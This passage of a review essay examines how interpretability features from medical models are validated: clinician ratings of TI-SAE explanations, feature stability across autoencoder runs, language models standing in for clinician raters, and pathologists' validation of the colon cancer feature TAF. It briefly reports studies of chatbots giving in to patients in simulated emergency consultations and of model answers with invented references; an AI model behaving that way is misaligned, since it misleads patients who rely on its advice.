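| Faithful to its source | 4 / 4 / 42 | 15 / 11 / 24 |

The clinicians preferred TI-SAE by a large margin on concepts, but the question favoured it. They had to choose which explanation identified groups of variables that change together "rather than listing individual abnormalities", and the rival method gave the writer a list of individual values. Their preference was weaker on the question about next steps, which is closer to what a doctor needs. On that question, one clinician chose each method 22 times and called six ties.

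The clinicians rarely agreed about individual patients. Fleiss' kappa, which extends kappa to more than two raters, was 0.04 for concepts, 0.18 for next steps and −0.06 for faithfulness. Agreement between the clinicians and GPT-4o was also close to zero, although both favoured TI-SAE overall. Yeo and colleagues attribute much of this to differences in how often raters chose a tie. On faithfulness, for example, one clinician called 45 of the 50 pairs a tie and another called none.

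The paper also cites as evidence that when two clinicians both chose a winner on concepts, they chose the same one 68% of the time. They would have agreed about 64% of the time by choosing independently, because every clinician chose TI-SAE more often than not. The low kappas are compatible with this overall preference, since raters can all favour one method without agreeing on where its advantage is greatest. But they mean that the verdict on any one patient's explanation is close to arbitrary.

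The preference may also have had little to do with the autoencoder. When the researchers removed the labels and descriptions but kept the variables, time windows and values, TI-SAE's lead on concepts fell from 33–15 to 24–23. When they instead had the language model first summarise the rival method's 75 values into concepts for each patient, the rival won 39–11. GPT-4o was the only judge in these tests, and clinicians might have reacted differently, since its judgements didn't match theirs on individual patients. But the simplest explanation of the results is that judges like text organised around named medical conditions, and a language model can write such text from either source.

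Yeo and colleagues respond that the labels depend on evidence from many patients, which only a shared set of features can provide. This is a fair defence of where the labels come from, but it doesn't show that a clinician would learn more about the model from them. The researchers also warn that the language model has enough medical knowledge to write a fluent explanation from any source.

### Training the autoencoder again

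All the rated features come from one autoencoder. Yeo and colleagues trained two more on the same predictive model, changing only the random starting numbers, and matched each feature to its closest counterpart in another run. They matched features mainly by the weights of their variables, then used the timing of their activity to choose among similar candidates.

| Comparison of matched features | Result | Random matches |
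|---|---|---|
| Similarity of variable weights (cosine) | 0.72 | 0.03 |
| Share at least two of their top three variables | 77% | 1.2% |
| Correlation of activity across patients | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| Similarity of hourly activity within patients (cosine) | 0.72 | 0.38 |

Cosine similarity is 1 for two lists of numbers in the same proportions and 0 for unrelated ones. The first two rows look strong partly because the researchers chose the matches by those same variables, while the random matches ignored them. The organ-system penalty also makes overlap more likely. For example, two sets of three variables drawn at random from the 12 in the respiratory group share at least two variables 13% of the time. With 1,280 features spread over ten organ systems, most such sets would have a close counterpart somewhere in another run, even if the autoencoder had learned nothing. A fairer baseline would draw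 random features from each organ system and match them the same way.

The correlation across patients is a more demanding measure, and it was only 0.41. Suppose two runs each have a feature made up of creatinine and urea, and a language model labels both "Acute Kidney Injury". A clinician might give both labels a 5. But at that correlation, the feature's strength in one run explains only about 17% of the variation in its strength across patients in the other. A doctor could see kidney injury near the top of one explanation and not in the other for the same patient, even though the prediction hadn't changed.

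Most of this variation comes from the features. When the researchers kept the features fixed and retrained only the selector, two selectors shared about 53 of their top 64 features for a patient, compared with about three by chance. When they retrained only the features, the correlation across patients was 0.36. Small changes in the input had little effect on the features. When the researchers deleted 5% of a patient's recorded values, the sets of windows selected before and after the deletion overlapped by 0.84 to 0.90.

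Yeo and colleagues also compared features from different predictive models. The variables matched about as well between models as between runs on the same model, with 78% to 88% of pairs sharing at least two of their three variables, but the correlation across patients was only 0.11 to 0.25. They conclude that the groupings of variables come largely from the data. If so, almost any model of these patients would yield much the same groupings, and a clinician's approval of one is weak evidence about how this particular model works.

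### How often features return in other studies

Researchers noticed this problem in language models before intensive care models. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that autoencoders with 131,000 features, trained on the same activity of the language model Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. They concluded that a set of features is a useful way to break down a model's activity but not a definitive list of what the model uses.

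The share of features that recurred was lower still in a clinical model. Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, studied a network trained on coded sequences of diagnoses, laboratory results and drugs. Across three runs, 21% of features recurred at the sixth layer, where they combine about 30 different codes on average, and 42% recurred at the input layer, where nearly half respond to a single code. The most reproducible features were therefore often the least interesting, such as a detector for one laboratory result.

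The feature that best predicted death in that study combined high troponin, a sign of heart damage, with a high white cell count. Clinicians would probably find it meaningful, but Sainsbury and colleagues advise treating individual features as illustrations, because about four in five don't reappear. The features also lost information. They predicted death from the first 48 hours of stays in MIMIC-IV with an AUC of 0.836, compared with 0.914 for the network's original internal numbers and 0.864 for a simple count of the codes.

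The 77% for TI-SAE isn't comparable with these figures, so it doesn't show that TI-SAE's features are more stable. Sainsbury and colleagues compared the features' directions in the network's internal activity, which correspond to the internal patterns, pₖ, in TI-SAE's formula. Yeo and colleagues compared TI-SAE's variable weights, which have at most three entries above zero, and don't report how stable the internal patterns were.

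*ECG-InterpBench* (Duan and Qiu, 2026), a benchmark for electrocardiogram models, shows that individual features can vary while the subspace they span, meaning all the directions that combinations of them can produce, stays similar. Duan and Qiu trained 450 autoencoders on six models, with three starting points for each setting. On 100,000 recordings, the average similarity of matched features ranged from 0.29 to 0.38, while the subspaces spanned by the most active features had an overlap of 0.70 to 0.78.

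Two runs of an autoencoder might describe the same condition with different features, just as two people can describe every location on a map using different directions, one with north and east and the other with north-east and north-west. For example, one run might pair lactate with blood pressure drugs and another might pair lactate with slow capillary refill, a sign of poor blood flow to the skin. Both would be describing failing circulation. *PhysSAE* (2026) gives the same interpretation of features in networks that solve physics equations. Those features had an average similarity of about 0.35 between runs.

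In Duan and Qiu's benchmark, the model with the most stable subspaces had the least stable individual features. A second model was the easiest to reconstruct from its features, and a third had the features that best tracked 49 standard measurements, such as heart rate. The benchmark didn't use clinicians' ratings, but its results give no reason to expect the model with the clearest features to also have the most reproducible ones.

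In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, a small language model, and counted how many of the other runs contained a close match for each feature. About 52% of features had a match in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% had one in at most 5%. Longer training reduced the share of unstable features at first, but the share levelled off at around 8%.

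Deleting the unstable features changed the model's predictions much less than deleting stable ones, even when the researchers deleted four times as many unstable features to compensate for their being active less often. They also tended to respond to superficial patterns such as fragments of words. Yet together they occupied much the same subspace in every run, which suggests that the autoencoders were dividing up a shared region in different ways. If clinical features behave similarly, losing an individual feature on retraining may do little harm to faithfulness, but it would still be a problem for the clinicians who had rated it.

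### What a rating is worth if the feature doesn't return

A good rating remains useful if a hospital keeps the same autoencoder without retraining it, because the clinicians rated one fixed set of features. When Yeo and colleagues tested those features on later patients from the same institution, faithfulness fell only from 0.149 to 0.130. However, 440 of the 1,280 features were never selected for the later patients, compared with 26 for the original patients. Some approved labels could therefore drop out of use as patients and practices change, even without retraining.

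The ratings no longer apply directly once developers retrain the autoencoder. A new feature with two of the same three variables might deserve the same label, but somebody would have to check, because the correlation across patients is low. That would be a lot of work at the pace of this study, in which four specialists rated 30 of the 479 labels and left the other 449 unrated even in the first run.

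Ratings are weaker evidence for broader claims, such as the claim that the predictive model has learned a concept of circulatory shock, or that a feature marks a real subtype of illness. If the feature depends on the autoencoder's random starting numbers, the model alone can't be the reason it exists, and a plausible label doesn't help rule out that dependence. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on a version of GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing about language. Automatic methods could still find convincing explanations for many of the features, but hardly any features were stable when the autoencoders were retrained.

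Stability can't replace the ratings either, since a feature might return every time because of a quirk in how a hospital records its data. Stability and ratings may still be related. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that a protein model's more stable features tended to match known biological concepts better, with a correlation of 0.51. Part of this correlation came from features that identify single amino acids, which are simple and easy to reproduce. In Gerasimov's study, a language model could tell stable from unstable features with 88% accuracy from their descriptions alone. Clinicians might be able to do the same with clinical labels, but nobody has tested this.

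Researchers could at least avoid asking clinicians to rate individual features that are likely to disappear in another training run. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) predicts from a single run which features will return, with an AUC of 0.87. Clinicians could then rate the stable features individually and the unstable ones in groups, for example by judging whether several features about circulation together describe shock.

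Yeo and colleagues could use TI-SAE's existing runs to test what clinicians' ratings measure. They could label the features from all the runs and show clinicians a mixture of stable features, unstable features and features with swapped labels, without saying which were which. If the swapped labels scored much lower, the ratings would reflect something about the features. If stable and unstable features scored the same, the ratings would not help predict which features survive retraining.

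## Language models as substitutes for clinician raters

A sparse autoencoder can produce far more features than clinicians have time to rate. Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, trained one with 16,384 features on MAIRA-2, a model that drafts chest X-ray reports. The four specialists in the intensive care study rated 30 labels. A panel rating 30 features at a time would need more than 500 batches to cover all of MAIRA-2's features once.

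Researchers therefore use language models to name features and to check the names. Most of these studies do not establish whether the results match what clinicians would say.

### Naming features and testing the names

Bouzid and colleagues used GPT-4o both to label features and to test the labels. For each feature, GPT-4o read 50 text examples, half of them with the feature active, and wrote a label. In a detection test, it then used the label to predict whether the feature was active in each of about 200 new examples. The predictions were scored with F1, which combines precision (the share of positive predictions that were right) and recall (the share of active examples that were found). Only 288 features, or 1.8%, scored above 0.75, and 46% scored below 0.5.

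A middling F1 score is little evidence that a label is good, because a label so vague that GPT-4o always predicts activity scores 0.67 when half the examples are active. Recall was consistently higher than precision, which suggests that many labels were too broad.

A high score also doesn't show that MAIRA-2 uses a feature the way its label implies. One feature, labelled as immediate notification of findings by telephone, scored 0.86. When the researchers artificially strengthened it, more than half of the drafted reports changed in unrelated ways, and almost none changed as the label suggests they should.

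Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, had the medical model MedGemma describe each feature from its CT and MRI images. A separate run of MedGemma saw the same images and had to pick the right description out of five. It succeeded for 83 of 100 features from one image model and 70 of 100 from another, where chance would give 20. However, the researchers had selected the 100 features that looked most coherent. They also drew the wrong descriptions at random from other features, so a mismatch in body part or scan type could often have given the answer away. Wesp and colleagues describe the results as proxy evidence and call expert evaluation a key next step.

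Researchers can also use judgements that experts have already made. *SAE-Audit* (2026), a study of clinical trial prediction, compared features with 167 attributes that experts had annotated. The researchers chose the best feature for each attribute on half the trials and tested it on the other half. Features detected 58 attributes with an F1 above 0.5, while a random set of patterns, used as a control, detected 19. The control shows how many matches a researcher could find just by searching through enough candidates.

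### MedConcept: checking concepts against the patient's report

Haque, Sultan and colleagues (2026), in *MedConcept*, also used text that doctors had already written, but a language model did the comparison. Their method finds concepts in abdominal CT scans and checks them against each patient's radiology report:

1. Merlin, a model trained to relate CT scans to text, turns a scan into a list of numbers.
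2. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the list as a combination of a few active features.
3. Each feature gets a name from a list of medical terms, which the researchers took from a standard medical vocabulary and expanded with ChatGPT. Merlin converts every term into numbers too, and the feature takes the term whose numbers are most similar to its own pattern.
4. The names of the patient's active features become the predicted concepts.
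5. MedGemma compares each concept with the report and gives probabilities for three verdicts: aligned (the report supports it), unaligned (the report contradicts or doesn't support it) and uncertain. The most probable verdict counts.

The patient's aligned score is the share of predicted concepts with that verdict. Suppose a report describes fluid in the abdomen and an enlarged spleen, and rules out kidney stones. With five predicted concepts, MedGemma might respond as follows:

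| Concept | Aligned | Unaligned | Uncertain | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascites (fluid in the abdomen) | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.03 | Aligned |
| Enlarged spleen | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.04 | Aligned |
| Kidney stone | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.02 | Unaligned |
| Gallstones | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.15 | Unaligned |
| Patchy | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.55 | Uncertain |

The patient scores 0.4 for aligned, 0.4 for unaligned and 0.2 for uncertain. The report rules out the kidney stone but doesn't mention gallstones. If the scan shows gallstones, the concept is right but still counts against the method.

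On the 25,494 scans of MerlinPlus, the median aligned score for the 25 most active concepts was about 0.30 to 0.35, or roughly eight concepts out of 25. On the 9,262 scans of AbdomenAtlas, the median aligned score was below 0.1 and the median unaligned score was above 0.8. Haque and colleagues think differences in the reports' detail and style probably explain part of the gap between the two datasets. If so, the score depends on the reports as well as the concepts, and can't be used to compare concepts across hospitals with different reporting habits.

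A study of other abdominal scans suggests that omissions are common. Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Glyph*, also trained a sparse autoencoder on Merlin's output, along with two others for reports and laboratory results. They kept the 397 of 4,285 features that were significantly associated with a later disease. Radiologists had not consistently documented nearly half of the imaging concepts among these. MedConcept would mark many such concepts as unaligned, although they may be the most useful for finding something new.

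Haque and colleagues also give no baseline for judging whether 0.30 is good, such as how many of a patient's concepts would match another patient's report by chance. They varied MedGemma's temperature, which controls how random its output is, and the scores barely changed. This shows that MedGemma's ratings are consistent, but they could still be wrong. No radiologist checked them, and the researchers leave validation with clinicians to future work.

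### MedSAE: correlation, entropy and names

Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025), in *MedSAE*, didn't use patients' reports to check their features. They trained a sparse autoencoder on MedCLIP, a model of chest X-rays, and calculated how strongly each feature's activity correlated with labelled findings such as an enlarged heart. They then measured how widely each feature's correlations were spread across the findings:

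pⱼ = |correlation with finding j| / sum of |correlations| over all findings

entropy = −Σⱼ pⱼ log₂ pⱼ

A feature that correlates with only one finding has an entropy of 0, and one that correlates equally with four has an entropy of 2. The average was 2.25 for the autoencoder's features and 2.38 for MedCLIP's original numbers. These values are equivalent to an even spread over about 4.8 and 5.2 findings, so the autoencoder's features were only slightly more specific on average. Entropy also doesn't reflect the overall strength of the correlations. A feature with a correlation of 0.02 with one finding and none with the others would still have an entropy of 0.

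MedGemma then named features based on the X-rays that activated them most and took a detection test with the images. After the researchers removed duplicate names, 21 features had an accuracy above 70%, compared with two of MedCLIP's original numbers. But the autoencoder has 8,192 features, about 30% of which are never active, while MedCLIP has 512 numbers. If MedGemma tested all the active features and all 512 numbers, about 0.4% of each exceeded 70%.

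The best-scoring name, at 82%, was "Severe pulmonary edema with significant air trapping and subcutaneous emphysema". A radiologist might well ask whether the feature responds to all three conditions or just one. The detection test can't show which if the same patients tend to have all three, and Renzulli and colleagues don't report asking a clinician. Because MedGemma both wrote and tested the names, it could make the same mistake in both steps, such as confusing two kinds of shadow on the lung.

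Outside medicine, a model's judgements are easy to check against people's. In *C²R* (2026), three people with no special expertise repeated the detection test on 30 features of a general language model, and GPT-5-mini's judgements matched theirs 97.3% of the time. This doesn't show that MedGemma's judgements would match those of radiologists, who can see things in an X-ray that most people can't.

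### Predicting which answer clinicians prefer

In *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026) asked clinicians about the model's answers rather than its concepts. The concepts were 17 broad disease categories, such as circulatory and musculoskeletal disease. Medical coders had already assigned each hospital discharge note to one of them. For each category, the researchers compared the average feature activity in notes inside and outside it. This gave them a direction in the model's internal activity, which they call a concept centre.

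They then took orthopaedic questions from HealthBench, a set of health conversations, and had the model Qwen3.5-27B answer each one three times. It had no assigned role the first time, the role of a matching specialist the second, and that of an unrelated specialist the third. For each answer, they calculated:

excess activity = average over the answer of (musculoskeletal activity − mean activity of all 17 concepts)

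Before the ratings began, the researchers recorded their prediction that clinicians would prefer the answer with the higher excess activity in every pair. A senior orthopaedic resident and a junior medical student rated the answers independently. They saw the answers in random order without the assigned roles, and could call a tie. The researchers excluded three of the 41 cases after the raters complained of invented references, which left 38 cases, 114 pairs and 228 judgements. The raters chose a winner in 194 of the judgements.

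| Difference in excess activity | Judgements matching the prediction | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All judgements | 108 of 194 | 55.7% |
| Smaller half | 44 of 97 | 45.4% |
| Larger half | 64 of 97 | 66.0% |
| Largest quarter | 38 of 50 | 76.0% |

Overall agreement is not significantly different from guessing. Agreement rises with the gap, as it should if the activity is related to quality, and 76% is a strong result. However, the breakdown by size of gap was not in the protocol, which included only overall agreement and agreement by type of comparison. The judgements also aren't independent, because both raters usually judged the same pair. The 50 judgements in the quarter with the largest gaps could come from as few as 25 pairs, so the reported significance is overstated.

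The assigned roles may explain some of the result. The raters preferred the answer with no role to the unrelated specialist's by 50 to 20, so always choosing the answer with no role would have matched 71% of those judgements. Excess activity matched 64%. Blinding was probably incomplete here too, because the role was evident in some answers. One included a claim to decades of experience as a haematologist.

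Overall, the activity measure predicted a rater's choice less well than the other rater's choice did. When the two raters, a student and a resident, both named a winner, they chose the same one in 59 of 87 pairs (68%). Their kappa over all three options, including ties, was 0.43. The student tended to reward complete answers, while the resident looked for technical errors and missing information about the patient.

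Even perfect prediction would not show that the concept's name is accurate. The raters never saw the concept, and they may have preferred answers that stayed on orthopaedics, which would also make the musculoskeletal concept more active. The coded notes provide better evidence for the name. The ten features that best identified a category were all active on its own notes, but on average fewer than one of them was active on notes from a neighbouring category. This supports a broad label such as "musculoskeletal disease", but it doesn't test labels as specific as those in the intensive care study.

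### Experts and language models correcting concepts

A concept bottleneck model lets a person overrule its concept scores, and a language model could also do this. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) compared people and language models in this role on an invented task, in which a model sorts pictures of robots into two types, Glorps and Drents. The concepts describe body parts, such as whether a robot has knees. The researchers wrote the rule that determines the type, so they knew the right value of every concept.

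The expert was simulated and gave the right answer for each concept 80% of the time; no human experts took part. The language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, was given the pictures and was also right about 80% of the time on average. Yet corrections from the simulated expert brought 42% of the improvement that perfect corrections would bring, while those from the language model brought only 11%.

The table shows the bottleneck model's accuracy when its concepts were exactly those in the rule. Without corrections, it was 84.5%.

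| Source of corrections | Up to one concept per robot | All concepts |
|---|---|---|
| True values | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| Simulated expert | 88.6% | 86.0% |
| Language model | 83.9% | 83.6% |
| Language model, with the expert's answers on knees | 88.5% | 85.7% |
| Simulated expert, with the language model's answers on knees | 84.0% | 84.0% |

Knees account for almost all of the difference. The bottleneck model couldn't detect them, and they needed correction most often, but the language model was right about them only 50% of the time, no better than guessing. On other concepts, the language model's correct answers mostly matched what the bottleneck model already had right.

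The experiment shows that average agreement with experts is a poor basis for accepting a substitute, because two sources with the same average can differ greatly in usefulness. It doesn't show that clinicians correct concepts better than language models. A real clinician wouldn't be equally accurate on every concept, and might struggle with the same one on which the model is least accurate. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is also a small model that newer ones have surpassed.

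Skirzyński and colleagues also used real clinicians' labels for seven concepts in a collection of skin lesion images. Replacing a bottleneck model's concept scores with these labels raised its accuracy from 69.0% to 83.8%. In a second model, trained on concept labels from an automatic method, correcting up to two concepts lowered accuracy from 69.7% to 60.0%. The researchers' tests on the robots suggest that the cause is concept leakage, in which a concept's score carries extra information that a correction removes. A clinician's correct label could therefore make this model's prediction worse.

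### When a substitute is justified

Published rates of agreement between language models and medical experts depend heavily on how researchers define agreement. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found 13 studies with rates from 66% to 96% and a median of 83%. In one of these studies, a model agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts 51% of the time.

The choice of clinician matters as well. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), two clinicians independently judged whether 50 answers expressed appropriate uncertainty, with a kappa of 0.47. All four language models were more lenient than the stricter clinician. Researchers who checked only whether the models agreed with one another could have missed this leniency.

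A fairer test of a language model is whether it agrees with experts as well as another expert would. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) formalises this comparison. At least three people rate the same 50 to 100 items. The test leaves out one person at a time and compares how well that person and the language model agree with the others. The model passes if, in at least half of these comparisons, it does about as well as the person left out, or better. The test lets the model do slightly worse than the person because its ratings are much cheaper.

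Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, developed a version that doesn't need the same people to rate every item. It repeatedly draws a random sample of items with three human ratings each, replaces one of the three with the model's rating, and recalculates agreement. The model passes if, in at least 95% of the samples:

agreement with the model included > human agreement − 0.1 × (1 − human agreement)

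Agreement is corrected for chance, as it is in kappa. If the clinicians' agreement is 0.40, for example, the allowed loss is 0.06, so agreement has to stay above 0.34. About 100 items are usually enough. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2, because a model that answers at random can pass when human agreement falls below 0.1.

They tried 18 language models on 20 collections of human ratings, mostly from outside medicine. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations with a standard prompt, and in 95 with the best prompt for each. The strongest model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed on 16 of the 20 collections with at least one prompt. One collection had known right answers, so they could use it to check the test itself. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, eight passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations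 did.

A pass applies only to the question tested. In Calderon and colleagues' study of skin lesion ratings, every model they tried passed the test for colour features, such as the number of colours in a lesion, but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders, which dermatologists also need. *AI Consilium* (2026) therefore recommends checking a model against physicians separately for each criterion.

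Language models that agree closely with clinicians can still miss a type of response that clinicians recognise. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), two physicians and a panel of three language models judged whether chatbots had given in to patients in simulated emergency consultations. The physicians' kappa with each other was 0.936, and their kappas with the panel were 0.957 and 0.936. On this question, the panel agreed with each physician at least as closely as the other physician did. But the physicians classed 5.3% and 10.5% of the conversations as avoidance, a category the panel never used.

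None of the studies of learned concepts described here meets the conditions for such a test. MedConcept and MedSAE have no clinician ratings for comparison, and the orthopaedic study has only two raters. In Yeo and colleagues' study, clinicians compared explanations, but their agreement with one another was below the recommended minimum of 0.2.

MedConcept would be the easiest to test. Three radiologists could each use the reports to mark the same 100 concepts as aligned, unaligned or uncertain, and the researchers could check whether replacing one radiologist with MedGemma lowers agreement too much. If MedGemma passed, it could reasonably judge the remaining concepts against their reports. The radiologists would still have to look at a sample of the scans to find out how many unaligned concepts are wrong and how many are findings the reports left out.

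## Pathologists scoring a colon cancer feature found by a model

Approval from a clinician or a language model shows that a concept looks right, but not that another doctor could recognise it in a new patient or that it would help predict what happens to that patient. Researchers have tested both for one sign of colon cancer, the tumour adipose feature (TAF), which consists of tumour cells close to fat. They found it with the help of a survival model, taught pathologists to see it, and checked whether patients with more of it died sooner.

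This is a harder test to pass than the rating scale in the intensive care study, because a meaningless feature scored by pathologists who don't know which patients died would match the deaths only by luck.

### From a risk score to a kind of tissue

Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, trained a model on microscope slides from 3,652 patients at the Medical University of Graz in Austria. The patients had stage II cancer, which has grown through the muscle of the bowel wall, or stage III cancer, which has reached the lymph nodes. Some stage II patients benefit from chemotherapy after surgery, but doctors find it hard to tell which ones.

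One network finds the tumour on each slide. A second turns patches of the tumour, each about half a millimetre across, into numbers, averages them and computes one risk score for the patient. The researchers trained this second network on survival times, without specifying any signs of disease. In two held-out groups of 1,239 and 738 patients, the score's AUC for predicting death from the cancer within five years was 0.70 and 0.69. Adding the score to known clinical features raised their AUC by 0.055 and 0.038.

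To find out what the score reflected, Wulczyn and colleagues tried to predict it from other information about each patient. They measured their success with R²:

R² = 1 − (squared error when predicting the score from the features) / (squared error when predicting the average score for everyone)

An R² of 0 means that the features don't help predict the model's score, and 1 means that they predict it exactly. The researchers adjusted R² for the number of features. Known clinical features, such as age, tumour grade and spread to the lymph nodes, had an R² of 0.18, so they reduce the typical error in predicting the score by only about 9%. R² here doesn't measure how well the score predicts survival, so the features could explain the score perfectly even if the model were useless.

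The researchers then made new features from the images:

1. A separate network, trained to recognise similarity between everyday photographs, turned each patch into a list of numbers.
2. An algorithm called k-means sorted 100,000 patches into 200 clusters. It assigns each patch to the nearest of 200 centres, moves each centre to the average of its patches, and repeats.
3. For each patient, the researchers calculated the percentage of tumour patches that fell into each cluster.
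4. They used these percentages to predict the risk score:

risk score ≈ β₀ + β₁ · (% in cluster 1) + … + β₂₀₀ · (% in cluster 200)

The 200 clusters predicted the score with an R² of 0.73 in the first group of patients and 0.80 in the second, and the ten most useful clusters reached 0.57 and 0.61. The clusters had an advantage over the clinical features because they came from the same images as the score, and a slide doesn't directly show a patient's age. Still, the clusters accounted for most of the variation in the score, so the researchers could show pathologists pictures of what it varied with.

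Pathologists described typical patches from the ten clusters. High-risk clusters mostly contained small groups of abnormal-looking cells, while tumours in low-risk clusters still formed glands. One cluster consisted of low-grade tumour that was out of focus. Patients with more of this cluster tended to have lower risk scores in the first group, but the association wasn't significant in the second. Anyone could learn to recognise a blurred patch, and two people would probably agree on it. But blur isn't a property of the disease, so recognition and agreement aren't enough without a link to outcomes.

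TAF was cluster 72. When the survival model scored individual patches, those with TAF averaged 2.76. The next highest cluster averaged 0.97, and the highest-scoring established warning sign, tumour cells inside small vessels, averaged 1.03. The computer-measured percentage of TAF in a patient's tumour had AUCs of 0.66 and 0.68 on its own, close to the whole model's.

TAF was associated with survival even among patients whose tumours had reached the same recorded depth. Depth matters here because most of the fat lies outside the bowel's muscle, so tumour cells near fat might simply mean that the cancer has grown deep. Doctors already record depth as part of the cancer's stage.

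### Learning to recognise the feature

Five of the researchers, including two anatomic pathologists, who diagnose disease from tissue, then learned to recognise TAF. They studied 50 examples, half of them the most typical patches in the cluster and half chosen at random. They practised on another 50 patches, with the clustering algorithm's answers as feedback, and then took a test of 200 new patches, half from the TAF cluster.

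The three non-pathologists were right for 90.0%, 93.0% and 95.5% of the patches, and the two pathologists for 87.0% and 90.5%. Guessing would give 50%. Recognising TAF in a patch evidently doesn't require medical training. Physicians were clearly better than students, however, at finding the intruder among clinical words.

"Right" here means agreeing with the algorithm. The pathologists agreed with each other more often, on 93.5% of the patches. They differed from the algorithm on 26 and 19 patches but from each other on only 13, so they must have both disagreed with it on the same 16 patches. Some of these disagreements may be due to faults in the cluster. The network used to form it was trained on everyday photographs, so it could group tissue that looks alike but means different things to a pathologist.

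### Scoring whole tumours

A test with isolated patches, half of them positive, is much easier than searching a patient's slides for a sign that may be absent. Such a test also doesn't show that a person's judgement predicts anything, because the computer measured the TAF used in the survival analysis. L’Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification*, tested whether pathologists' judgement does, using 258 consecutive patients at a hospital in Monza, Italy, 119 with stage II cancer and 139 with stage III.

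Two pathologists with 8 and 12 years' experience of digestive diseases scored TAF. To prepare, they discussed the patches from the first study, looked at examples at several magnifications and compared their judgements on some of the hospital's archived cases. They then independently examined every tumour slide under an ordinary microscope, without knowing the patients' outcomes. They scored TAF as absent in 138 patients, unifocal (in one place) in 26, multifocal in 31 and widespread in 63.

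The two pathologists gave the same score in 72% of cases. They agreed on whether TAF was widespread in 90%, with a kappa of 0.69 (interval 0.58 to 0.80). L'Imperio and colleagues compare this kappa with published values for two signs that pathologists already use. Those values are 0.23 to 0.28 for tumour cells in small vessels on the same kind of slide, and 0.41 to 0.93 for tumour budding, in which single cells or tiny clusters break away from the tumour. The two pathologists then settled their disagreements together, so the survival results are based on their joint scores and might be weaker for one pathologist working alone.

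Before any adjustment, 25 of the 63 patients with widespread TAF (40%) had died within two years, compared with 32 of the other 195 (16%). By four years, 54% and 31% had died, respectively.

The researchers then calculated hazard ratios, which compare the death rates of two groups. A ratio of 1.55 means that one group's death rate is 55% higher than the other's.

| TAF and adjustment | Death from any cause | Death from colorectal cancer |
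|---|---|---|
| Multifocal or widespread, adjusted for stage | 1.55 (1.07–2.25) | 1.86 (0.95–3.62) |
| Widespread, adjusted for stage | 1.87 (1.23–2.85) | 2.29 (1.09–4.70) |
| Widespread, also adjusted for age, sex, grade, tumour type, vessel invasion and location | 1.79 (1.14–2.81) | 2.19 (1.01–4.75) |

The first row shows the main analysis the researchers had planned, and it isn't significant for deaths from the cancer itself. Adjusting for the additional risk factors barely changed the results for widespread TAF, which suggests that the feature adds information to what pathologists already report.

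L'Imperio and colleagues describe the risk as rising with the amount of TAF, but the results look more like a threshold. Compared with patients with no TAF, the hazard ratio for death from any cause was 0.91 for unifocal TAF and 1.00 for multifocal TAF. Both confidence intervals are wide, so a gradual rise is still possible.

Within two years, 15 (24%) of the patients with widespread TAF had died of causes not recorded as colorectal cancer, compared with 24 (12%) of the others. A sign of aggressive cancer shouldn't predict other deaths this well. L'Imperio and colleagues warn that incomplete records may have hidden some cancer deaths, which could explain the difference. Alternatively, patients with widespread TAF may have been frailer in ways that the adjustments missed. Only 36 cancer deaths were recorded, too few to tell which explanation is right.

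### The same sign, found by eye

Google wrote in *Learning from deep learning* (2023) that, to its knowledge, this work was the first to show that medical experts can learn new prognostic features from machine learning. But according to *The SARIFA biomarker in the context of basic research of lipid-driven cancers* (2024), a group of pathologists reported a very similar feature in the same year as the first TAF study. They had noticed it through the microscope and called it SARIFA, for Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Areas.

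A tumour is SARIFA-positive if at least one gland, or one group of at least five tumour cells, directly touches fat cells at the tumour's advancing edge, with no inflammation or scar-like tissue in between. The five-cell minimum distinguishes SARIFA from tumour budding, which involves no more than four cells. TAF requires only that tumour cells are near fat, whether or not they are at the advancing edge.

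In *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker*, Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues (2024) checked how many of the published TAF patches also met the definition of SARIFA.

| Patches from the first TAF study | Also show SARIFA |
|---|---|
| TAF, closest to the cluster's centre | 25 of 25 |
| TAF, random examples for learning | 16 of 25 |
| TAF, practice | 13 of 25 |
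| TAF, final test | 63 of 100 |
| Not TAF, practice and final test | 0 of 125 |

Of the 175 TAF patches, 117 (67%) showed SARIFA. In many of the others, a strip of tissue separated the tumour from the fat, or only mucus touched the fat. A few contained inflammation or clusters of nerve cells that resemble cancer. The two pathologists may have jointly overruled the algorithm on patches like these.

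The overlap supports the concept because the two groups are unlikely to have made the same mistake. If TAF came from a quirk of the Graz slides or of the clustering network, pathologists in Germany looking through a microscope would have had no reason to describe nearly the same thing. A network trained only on survival times would also be unlikely to score contact with fat so highly if the pathologists had noticed it because it fitted a theory they liked. The two discoveries could still share a weakness, since both used routinely stained slides and past patients. Researchers from both groups also worked together on the comparison, so it was not independent in the way the discoveries were.

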